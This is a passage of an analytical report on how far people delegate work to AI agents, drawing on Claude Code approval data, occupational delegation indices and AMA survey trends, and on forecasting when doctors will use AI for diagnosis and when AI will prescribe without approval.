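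### When approval becomes a habit

Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) reports that long-running agent tasks make up a growing part of Claude sessions, whereas a year earlier most use was conversation. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, using a model to classify the decisions in each. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but delegated to Claude about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

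People who knew more about the subject delegated more to AI. One instruction from a novice led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while one from an expert led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. This may be partly because experts can say exactly what they want, and it suggests that people also delegate work they could do themselves.

The kind of work changed too. Fixing broken code fell from 33% of sessions to 19%, while running and deploying software rose from 14% to 21%. Mistakes in a live system reach its users, so the stakes may have risen along with autonomy. But the researchers didn't score risk, and the mix of users was changing.

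Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) announced that new sessions on its individual and team plans would, by default, no longer ask the user to approve each action. Instead, an automated check blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. In late October the company said that most of its other apps on these plans would switch to the same default the following week. Many people therefore began delegating more because a supplier changed a setting, so after the change the share of sessions with automatic approval is a much weaker measure of how far users trust the agent.

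Many users had hardly been reading the requests anyway. Users approved 97% of them, and 62% had at some point switched off the checks or told the program to stop asking about system commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Most of the reading achieves nothing, as with the allergy alerts that clinicians dismissed. At ten seconds a request, users spend about five and a half minutes reading for each request they reject, which is worthwhile only if the unwanted action would have been hard to undo.

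A developer who approves requests without reading them is officially on the fourth rung but in practice on the fifth. One of the software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) admitted to approving requests with little thought when rushing to finish something. In the survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers who found supervision more demanding were more likely to agree that they approved code they didn't fully understand.

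Anthropic's users were less ready to approve plans, rejecting 39% of them when Claude presented a plan for the whole job. A decision about a plan covers dozens of actions and gives the user something to think about. Rules that require a person to approve each action could therefore produce less real supervision than rules that require approval of the plan.

The volume of work makes this worse. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees did. Even non-technical staff would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. At that point people no longer read all of it, whether or not they trust the agent.

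### Do people delegate low-stakes work first?

The evidence on software developers supports the forecast better than the surveys of doctors or lawyers do. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers, interviewed 53, and found that they often gave Claude tasks that were low-stakes, boring or easy to verify. *Hedwig* (2026), which describes a coding agent with adjustable autonomy, reports that the same programmer may want strict control over some files and much less over others. When Anthropic made automatic checks the default, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

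What developers want fits this too. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 66% of about 175 answers on what would make developers give an agent more autonomy mentioned reliability. But 59% asked for limits on what the agent could touch, or for ways to see or undo its actions. These controls reduce the harm from errors or make them easier to catch, without making the AI more accurate.

Trust alone doesn't seem to be enough for people to delegate to AI. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026), 56 people, mostly engineering students, saw an AI's answers to questions about short videos of everyday activities. After each of seven videos, they rated their trust and said whether they would let the AI summarise a similar one. In 59% of cases they would use the AI but check the result, in 29% they would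 refuse its help, and in 12% they would leave the job to it. Even when they gave the highest trust rating, they chose to check the result 58% of the time and to delegate fully 42% of the time.

Participants also grew more willing to delegate from one video to the next, beyond what their trust ratings could explain. The odds of choosing a more hands-off option rose by about 22% with each video, so by the seventh they were roughly three times as high as at the first. The cause could be familiarity or boredom, or the later videos may have been easier, since many participants saw them in a fixed order. The choices were also stated intentions, and nothing was at stake in the task.

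### How much work could people delegate?

The evidence for other occupations is mostly estimates. In *The Delegation Divide*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) had two Claude models rate all 18,796 task descriptions in O\*NET on four levels. At level 0 an agent is no real help, and at level 1 it assists a person who does the task. At level 2 an agent does substantial parts alone, but a person has to do at least one essential step or check the work before use. At level 3 an agent completes the task, and the person only assigns it and accepts the result. When the two models disagreed, the study used the lower rating.

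The main result, with tasks weighted by employment in 146 countries, is that 35.2% of the world's task time is at least partly delegable and 2.5% is fully delegable. "Task time" is a loose name, because the weights are how important and how frequent a task is, and a level 2 task counts in full even if the agent does only part of it. The paper's estimate of the share of time an agent could take over is 29.5%.

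The results for three groups of workers are the most relevant to the forecast. The models also flagged four barriers to full delegation: physical work, access to systems or data, accountability (law, licence or liability requires a person) and trust (the work depends on personal contact or persuasion). The table shows the last two.

| Share of work | Managers | Professionals | Clerical workers |
|---|---|---|---|
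| **At least partly delegable** | 81.8% | 69.9% | 78.3% |
| **Accountability barrier** | 35.5% | 44.8% | 10.8% |
| **Trust barrier** | 51.6% | 50.2% | 18.0% |

Managers, professionals and clerks have fairly similar shares of work that can be partly delegated, but clerks have by far the largest share that can be fully delegated, and managers and professionals have very little. The index therefore predicts that AI will take part in the work of all three groups but complete mainly clerical tasks. Full delegation was most likely for tasks that the models estimated would take a person about 12 minutes. A longer task is more likely to include a step that needs a person, and one such step is enough to keep the whole task at level 2.

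These estimates depend heavily on who rates the tasks and how the models are prompted. The headline figure would have been 35.3% using only the first model's ratings and 51.4% using only the second's. Telling the first model that it was a coding agent with tools raised the share of tasks it rated delegable in a test sample from 37.6% to 56.8%. The figure for full delegation is probably the less reliable of the two. A group led by one of the paper's authors rated 300 tasks without seeing the models' answers and judged 50 fully delegable, but the models had put 42 of those at level 2. People and models mostly agreed that an agent could do the work but disagreed about whether someone had to check it.

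The index also mixes what agents can do with what the rules allow. The models are instructed to ignore the law, but according to the paper, a radiology report stays below level 3 because a licensed radiologist must sign it. Some of the gap between professionals and clerks may therefore reflect today's licensing rules. Across occupations, the index correlates at 0.93 with the 2024 exposure score that Bick and colleagues compared with actual use, but at only 0.69 with observed use of Claude.

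### Who has built agents?

Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, looked for evidence of delegation that had already happened. Programmers and others publish "skill files" on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Each file tells an agent how to carry out a recurring job. Writing one takes effort, so it is a stronger sign of commitment than asking a chatbot a single question. They kept about 888,000 files that described work and used a language model to measure how close each was in meaning to nearly 18,000 O\*NET tasks. They then averaged the results for each of 748 occupations.

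Better-paid occupations matched the skill files more closely among those that need a bachelor's degree or less, but less closely among those that need a master's degree or more. A separate collection from Manus, a company that makes AI agents, showed the same pattern. The researchers note that what AI can technically do doesn't explain why the best-paid occupations in the more educated group matched less.

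They suggest that the work of highly trained people may be hard to write down in advance, or that these professionals may have the power to decide how quickly their work becomes routine. High stakes could be part of either reason, since surgeons and judges have discretion partly because their decisions are grave. But pay is a poor measure of stakes, and the study didn't use a better one.

Another possible explanation is that highly paid specialists don't post their working methods in public, where clients and competitors could read them. The method also doesn't identify who uses a skill file. If a programmer writes a skill for summarising medical papers, the score for doctors can rise even though no doctor has delegated anything. Skill files don't show whether the agent needs approval, so some of what is counted as delegation belongs on the fourth rung or lower.

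### Is software a guide to other professions?

Programmers delegate work to AI that many other professionals do themselves. Anthropic calls it an open question whether other professions are just a few years behind. Its researchers point out that people can test code by running it, whereas checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take as much expertise as doing it.

Tests make checking for some errors almost effortless, and the developer can run the same ones after every change. Being able to undo changes matters just as much. Programmers normally keep every earlier version of their files, so they can restore yesterday's program if the agent breaks it. Tests and saved versions together let someone learn an agent's error rate quickly, with little effort or harm. A doctor who waits months to hear about a missed diagnosis can't do that. An agent that works on code also has everything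 it needs on one computer. For managers, professionals and clerks, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño's models flagged access to systems or data as an obstacle in 64% to 74% of the work.

Some programming is risky, though. Deleting a live database can be as irreversible as sending a patient the wrong drug, and developers behave more like doctors when doing that kind of work. It is therefore more useful to compare tasks than professions, and some tasks in every profession resemble ordinary programming. For example, an accountant can check whether a reconciliation balances, and a program can check that every case cited in a legal brief exists, though not that the brief makes the right argument.

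Some delegation in other fields also consists of programming. Management, sales and legal workers were the fastest-growing groups outside software in Anthropic's June data. Anthropic's example of legal use is a lawyer who has Claude write a script that flags missing clauses in a folder of contracts. She can test the script on a contract whose gaps she already knows, and she still decides what the gaps mean. In sessions that produced code, people outside software had verified success 29% of the time, compared with 34% for those in software jobs. These rates are good evidence that lawyers can delegate programming, but they don't measure whether lawyers can delegate legal advice.

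Companies that build AI into their own systems already delegate more to it than people who use a chatbot. Anthropic's *Economic Index Report* found in September 2025 that 77% of business use through its programming interface was automation, in which the customer hands over the task, compared with about half of use on its website. Businesses used the interface more for coding and office administration, while website users did more education and writing. This matches the forecast that clerical work will be delegated earlier, although automated clerical tasks can still be high-stakes.

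Anthropic's staff use agents for work other than coding. Wilmers and colleagues found that as agents spread through the company, it closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts. Anthropic is an unusually favourable place for this, because it makes agents and its staff know the agents' faults. Processing a contract is also a different task from deciding whether to sign it.

Of the professions covered here, accounting is probably the most like software, because a second program can recalculate much of the work and an accountant can often amend a return after filing it. Litigation is less like software, since a court may not let a lawyer withdraw an argument and the verdict doesn't reveal which argument failed. Treatment decisions are even less like it, except in cases such as Utah's renewals, where the drug is familiar and a doctor can stop it at the next review.

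## How fast high-stakes use is likely to follow

Estimating when high-stakes use will follow requires figures for the same task in the same profession at several points in time. The AMA's surveys of American doctors, from August 2023, November 2024 and January 2026, come closest to providing them. Most other surveys of professionals cover a single date or don't report tasks separately.

### Fitting a curve to three surveys

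An S-curve is awkward to extend by eye because it steepens and then flattens. Statisticians get around this by working with odds, the share of people who use AI for a task divided by the share who don't. Adoption of 20% means odds of 0.25, and adoption of 50% means odds of 1. If adoption follows the S-curve from the first section and eventually reaches everyone, the natural logarithm of the odds, called the logit, rises in a straight line:

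$$\ln\frac{A(t)}{1-A(t)} = r(t-m)$$

As before, *A* is the share of the group using AI in year *t*, *r* is the speed of adoption, and *m* is the year when half the group uses AI. The logit of *A* rises by *r* each year and reaches zero in year *m*, so two surveys are enough to draw the line and find *m*.

In August 2023, 6% of doctors used AI to summarise research, or odds of 0.064. By January 2026, 39% did, and the odds had risen tenfold to 0.64. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.30, and the surveys were 29 months (2.42 years) apart, so the logit rose by about 0.95 a year. It was −0.45 in January 2026, and at that rate would reach zero, which corresponds to 50% of doctors, in roughly another six months. The table shows the same calculation for two other uses.

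| Use | August 2023 | January 2026 | Yearly rise in logit | Half of doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research summaries | 6% | 39% | 0.95 | Mid-2026 |
| Visit notes and billing codes | 13% | 28% | 0.40 | Mid-2028 |
| Assistive diagnosis | 11% | 17% | 0.21 | 2033 |

A yearly rise of 0.95 in the log-odds multiplies the odds by 2.6 each year, while a rise of 0.21 multiplies them by only 1.2. The forecast date for research summaries has already passed and was probably about right, since the OpenEvidence study found around half of American doctors using that one search tool by the middle of 2026. But that forecast looked only six months ahead, while the one for diagnosis looks more than seven years ahead.

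### How easily the dates move

The fit above uses only the first and last surveys, so the middle one can serve as a test. Someone who drew the line in November 2024, from the two surveys then available, would have made these predictions for January 2026:

| Use | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Research summaries | 25% | 39% |
| Visit notes and billing codes | 31% | 28% |
| Assistive diagnosis | 13% | 17% |

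The prediction for notes was close. The prediction for diagnosis was off by only four points, but one extra survey moved the forecast of when half of doctors will use AI for diagnosis from about 2050, based on the first two surveys, to 2030, based on the last two.

Sampling error adds more uncertainty. The 2023 figure comes from 1,081 doctors and the 2026 figure from 1,342, so the date could fall anywhere from late 2030 to about 2041. The AMA also changed its survey in 2026, partly by lengthening the list of uses. If the changes added just two points to the diagnosis figure, the date would move from 2033 to the end of 2037.

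The fit also assumes that every doctor will eventually use AI for diagnosis, but in 2024 only 54% called this use relevant to their practice. If use levelled off at 54%, the same data would have it reaching 50% in 2039, and if it levelled off below 50%, it would never reach that level.

A new product can also change the slope. The logit for research summaries rose by 0.68 a year between the first two surveys and by 1.25 a year between the last two, when OpenEvidence's audience grew rapidly. A forecaster could not have predicted that change from the earlier figures. Use of AI for diagnosis could speed up in the same way if the big suppliers of medical records software began showing suggested diagnoses at every visit.

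British figures for the same task lead to a different estimate. The share of all GPs who had used generative AI to suggest a diagnosis rose from 6% in February 2024 to 14% in January 2026, a rise in the logit of 0.49 per year. At that rate, half of GPs would have done so by autumn 2029. The British question counts anyone who has ever tried it, a lower bar than the AMA's "incorporate into your practice".

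### What doctors expected to do

A forecaster can ask people about their plans instead of extending a trend. In November 2024, the AMA asked doctors when they expected to start using each kind of AI. The January 2026 survey shows how many had started.

| Use | Using it, 2024 | Using it or expecting to within a year, 2024 | Using it, 2026 | Share of the expected growth that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
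| Research summaries | 13% | 55% | 39% | 62% |
| Visit notes and billing codes | 21% | 55% | 28% | 21% |
| Assistive diagnosis | 12% | 51% | 17% | 13% |
| Translation | 14% | 57% | 18% | 9% |

The figures for actual use and for plans may cover different groups of doctors. Those for actual use cover all doctors who answered that question, 1,183 in 2024 and 1,342 in 2026. The AMA did not publish how many doctors answered the 2024 question about plans, or say whether it asked everyone. In 2026 it asked the equivalent question only of doctors who had rated a use at least 3 out of 5 for relevance.

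If the AMA applied a similar filter in 2024, the plans cover fewer doctors than they seem to. That year, 65% of doctors called research summaries a relevant use of AI, and 54% said the same of diagnosis. Multiplying by those shares reduces the 55% for research summaries to about 36% of all doctors, and the 51% for diagnosis to about 28%. Doctors would then have slightly underestimated their use of AI for research but still overestimated their use of it for diagnosis by 11 points. The true figures probably lie between the original and adjusted ones, because a filter that admits middling ratings would let more doctors through.

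The answers were also imprecise. In the same 2024 survey, 31% of those who answered the question about plans said they already used AI for diagnosis or would start immediately, but only 12% of doctors listed AI for diagnosis among the tools they used.

Doctors' expectations had been just as wrong the year before. In August 2023, 40% were using AI for diagnosis or expected to within a year, and 37% were using it for research summaries or expected to. Fifteen months later, 12% were using it for diagnosis and 13% for research summaries. In the following round, after a convenient product had arrived, doctors came much closer to carrying out their plans for research. Plans therefore seem to measure interest, which turns into use when a tool fits into the working day.

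Nearly as many doctors expected to use AI for diagnosis (51%) as for notes (55%). This matters for the forecast that low-stakes tasks come first, because few of these doctors seem to have been waiting until they trusted AI with paperwork before using it for diagnosis. They may instead have lacked a good tool, time or their employer's permission, or they may have found it easier to express interest in a survey than to rely on AI with a patient in the room.

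In January 2026, 45% of doctors who thought diagnosis relevant expected to be using AI for it by the end of the year, compared with 70% for research summaries. If use again grows by only 13% as much as doctors expect, the share using AI for diagnosis will be about 21% by early 2027. The fitted line gives 20%. The agreement is encouraging, but the mismatch between the groups makes the 21% estimate very rough.

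### Growth rates from earlier technology

Clinical software usually took 20 to 40 years or more to go from the first working system to use at half of sites. At that pace, counting from ChatGPT's release in late 2022, half of doctors would be using AI for diagnosis sometime between the 2040s and the 2060s.

During most of those delays, the software was too crude or the equipment too rare for anyone to buy it. Doctors can already get a usable suggestion from a chatbot, so a better comparison is how fast earlier tools spread once they were in use. The yearly rise in the logit of adoption gives a common measure of that speed.

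| Technology | Change in adoption | Yearly rise in logit |
|---|---|---|
| Basic hospital records, US | 6.6% to 75%, 2009–2014 | 0.75 |
| Records with full decision support, US | 3.6% to 63.2%, 2009–2019 | 0.38 |
| Mammography software, Medicare scans | 39% to 74%, 2004–2008 | 0.37 |

Starting from 17% in January 2026, the share of doctors using AI for diagnosis would reach half in spring 2030 at a rate of 0.37, or in early 2028 at a rate of 0.75. All three technologies received government funding, which AI for diagnosis mostly lacks, although a chatbot costs far less than a hospital record system. The three also succeeded, while MYCIN and de Dombal's program for abdominal pain never reached half of their potential users, so the average rate across every tool that once looked promising would be much lower.

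Models are improving much faster than clinical software ever did, which should shorten the wait for a tool good enough to use (31 years in mammography). Faster improvement has less effect on how quickly a tool spreads afterwards, which depends mostly on payment and workflow. The AMA's figures are consistent with this, though they can't prove it. The logit for diagnosis rose by 0.08 a year before November 2024 and by 0.35 a year afterwards, as models got better, and the later rate is close to those for mammography software and full hospital records. The later rate therefore seems a better guide than the average, and using it would move the date from 2033 to about 2030.

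### How earlier forecasts about AI have fared

Whether to shift the dates further depends on how wrong people have been about AI so far. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests, were among the furthest off. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

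The largest forecasting errors were about what AI can do. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, the most famous in mathematics, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one. Todd had forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

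Forecasters' errors about use at work were much smaller. Todd reports that most expected AI to assist with 4% of work at the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. They were right that employment and economic output would not change much by now.

The 4% came from the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of experts on AI. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median forecast of 339 experts was that generative AI would assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030. A prediction-market page, *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, gives the full path as 4% in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030. On that path, the share would not have reached 5.7% until about the end of 2026, so actual use was roughly a year ahead of the forecast.

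On this path, the logit rises by about 0.33 a year. If the share of work hours assisted by AI starts at 5.7% at the end of 2025 and its logit keeps rising at that rate, it would reach about 24% by the end of 2030. The few traders on that page also expected more than the panel did, putting slightly better than even odds on more than 20%. None of these figures separates high-stakes work from the rest, and the share of hours is always far below the share of people who use AI at all. Only 15% of American workers used AI daily in May 2026, according to Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, a page on a public forecasting site.

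Todd chose which forecasts to score and has long argued that AI will advance quickly, so his selection may exaggerate the errors. The research group Epoch AI checked a survey of predictions for 2025 and found that most of the median forecasts were fairly close. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%, but the median for a test of hacking skills was 20 points too low. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its predictions since 2018 and counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong.

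Both records cover only short-range forecasts, and the errors seem to grow with range. Forecasters are also still making them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 its experts expected the best model to complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success, by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, a model had already reached 3.1 hours.

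A forecast of adoption should therefore allow for models much better than experts expect, but only a modest speed-up in use. On the one measure of work with a scored forecast, progress in use was a year ahead of the experts' forecast, while model progress on FrontierMath was more than three years ahead of the forecast of one of the more optimistic panellists. Forecasters can reasonably move adoption dates forward by a year or two, but better models alone would not justify moving them forward by a decade.

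### Forecasts

Consulting AI about a serious decision needs a separate forecast from letting it decide, because anyone with a phone can consult AI, but letting it decide requires an institution's permission. The ranges in the table are judgements rather than model outputs, and each is meant to have about an 80% chance of containing the true date.

| Event in the United States | Most likely date | Range |
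|---|---|---|
| Half of doctors use AI to look up answers about patients' care | Already, in 2026 | – |
| Half of doctors use AI for diagnosis, as the AMA asks it | 2030 | 2028–2037 |
| An AI in Utah prescribes for mild conditions before any doctor sees the case | 2027 | 2026–2029 |
| An AI starts or changes drugs that can kill at the wrong dose, without a doctor's approval, outside a pilot | 2033 | 2029–2045 |
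| AI issues most medication without a doctor's approval | Mid-2040s | 2036 to after 2060 |

### AI as an adviser

The central date for diagnosis assumes that use keeps growing at its pace since 2024, which would bring it to half of doctors in 2030. The early end of the range allows for growth as fast as that of subsidised hospital records, and the late end allows for a low ceiling or a return to the slower average rate. Doctors might also stop thinking of a chatbot question as "assistive diagnosis" and tick "research summaries" instead, which would keep the AMA's figure low while the practice spread.

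Other professions lack a survey series as good as the AMA's, but AI is already widely used for some consequential tasks. About half of American workers who do legal research regularly used AI for it by May 2026. For rulings, settlement advice and audit opinions, nobody has published answers to the same survey question at three dates, so any adoption curve would be guesswork.

The next AMA survey will be the quickest test, if it repeats the question. At the recent rate, about 22% of doctors would be using AI for diagnosis in January 2027. A result of 27% would suggest that half of doctors will do so by late 2028, while 19% would suggest about 2037. Sampling error is about two points either way, so only a result well outside the low twenties should change the forecast.

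Some events would justify forecasting an earlier date even before a survey came out. Medical-record suppliers could switch on suggested diagnoses by default, as hospitals did with drug alerts. Insurers could start paying for AI-supported diagnosis. A court could hold a doctor negligent for failing to consult AI, in which case the standard of care would encourage AI use instead of discouraging it. A later date would be justified if a court ruled against a doctor who followed bad AI advice, employers blocked general chatbots, or the FDA reversed its relaxed policy on decision support.

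### AI deciding alone

Utah's pilots make it likely that delegation to AI will begin soon. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that three programmes approved that autumn could end with AI providing medication and care plans without human review. One is Nolla's acne service, and ASCO AI in Oncology lists the others as prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. Nolla's AI needs only 100 patients under full supervision before it can prescribe first and have doctors check afterwards. These are mild cases, so reaching that stage would be little evidence of how soon AI will handle chest pain in the same way.

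Companies' own figures are a poor guide to how soon the later stages will follow. Before results from the refill pilot came out, Doctronic told Fortune (2026) that its AI matched clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. In the pilot's first five months, doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals it recommended, Fierce Healthcare reported. The two figures may cover different decisions, and the disputed cases were mostly mild, but a disagreement rate about eleven times higher helps explain why the pilot was still in its first stage in August.

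Drugs that can kill at the wrong dose come later in the forecast because they need far more evidence. Showing an error rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without an error, many more than the current pilots require. Utah can waive its rules for a company for at most three years, so Doctronic's permission will run out by early 2029 unless lawmakers make it permanent. A safe record in several states by then could support an ordinary licence in the early 2030s.

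The longest forecast, for most American medication, can be checked with the logit. Suppose that AI issues one prescription in 10,000 without approval in 2028, which would require several states to follow Utah. If the logit then rose by 0.95 a year, the fastest rate among the doctors' uses above, AI would issue half of prescriptions without approval by about 2038. It would reach half by about 2040 at 0.75 a year, the rate for subsidised hospital records, and by about 2051 at 0.40 a year, the rate for visit notes.

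The Metaculus question *When will AI independently prescribe the majority of medication in the U.S.?* has a median forecast of November 2046, with a range from 2038 to 2068. Only 26 people had contributed, so the forecast carries little weight. Renewals count toward the majority, so AI could issue most medication while doctors still chose nearly every new drug.

Some doctors expect delegation much sooner. epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, summarises an article whose four authors anticipate autonomous AI in some clinical workflows by 2030. Two of the four have commercial interests in the technology, one as chief executive of an AI clinic company and the other as an investor in that company and in OpenAI. According to the summary, payment systems have no category for care without a clinician, and regulation and liability rules assume a human supervisor.

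Payment may be less of an obstacle for cheap services than for hospital care, because patients can pay for them without an insurer. Nolla's subscription, for example, starts at \$4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Liability and regulation are harder to avoid.

There is also a medical argument against keeping a person in charge. Ezekiel Emanuel, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, expects autonomous AI to outperform clinicians at gathering information, diagnosing and recommending treatment (Southwick 2026). As models become more accurate, a doctor who overrules them could make the results worse. If trials show this for serious illnesses, the case for requiring approval would weaken quickly, and the dates in the table would be too late. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that the spread will take decades would then be wrong for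 delegation as well as for advice.

Institutions, however, tend to change slowly even when a technology is ready. One forecaster on the Metaculus hub expects new companies built around AI to need several years to displace existing ones, and notes that jobs in photographic processing took five years to halve after digital cameras had made the work almost obsolete. Hospitals and courts face less competition than photo shops did, so they may change even more slowly.

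Most of the signs to watch are in public records. The dates would come a few years earlier if Doctronic moved out of its first stage, a second state allowed AI to prescribe, an insurer created a payment for care with no clinician, or Utah passed a law to replace its temporary waivers. The later dates become more likely if the waivers expire without such a law, the FDA decides that Nolla's system is a medical device needing review, or a patient dies after an unsupervised prescription.

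Official permission could also lag behind what professionals do. Programmers using Claude Code approved nearly all of its requests, many with little thought, and a doctor who has to approve hundreds of prescription renewals a day may do the same. Hospitals could detect this by recording how long doctors spend on each approval and planting a few errors to see how many they catch. If doctors approve serious decisions in a few seconds and miss most of the planted errors, AI is in effect already making those decisions alone, even if the rules require a doctor's approval.
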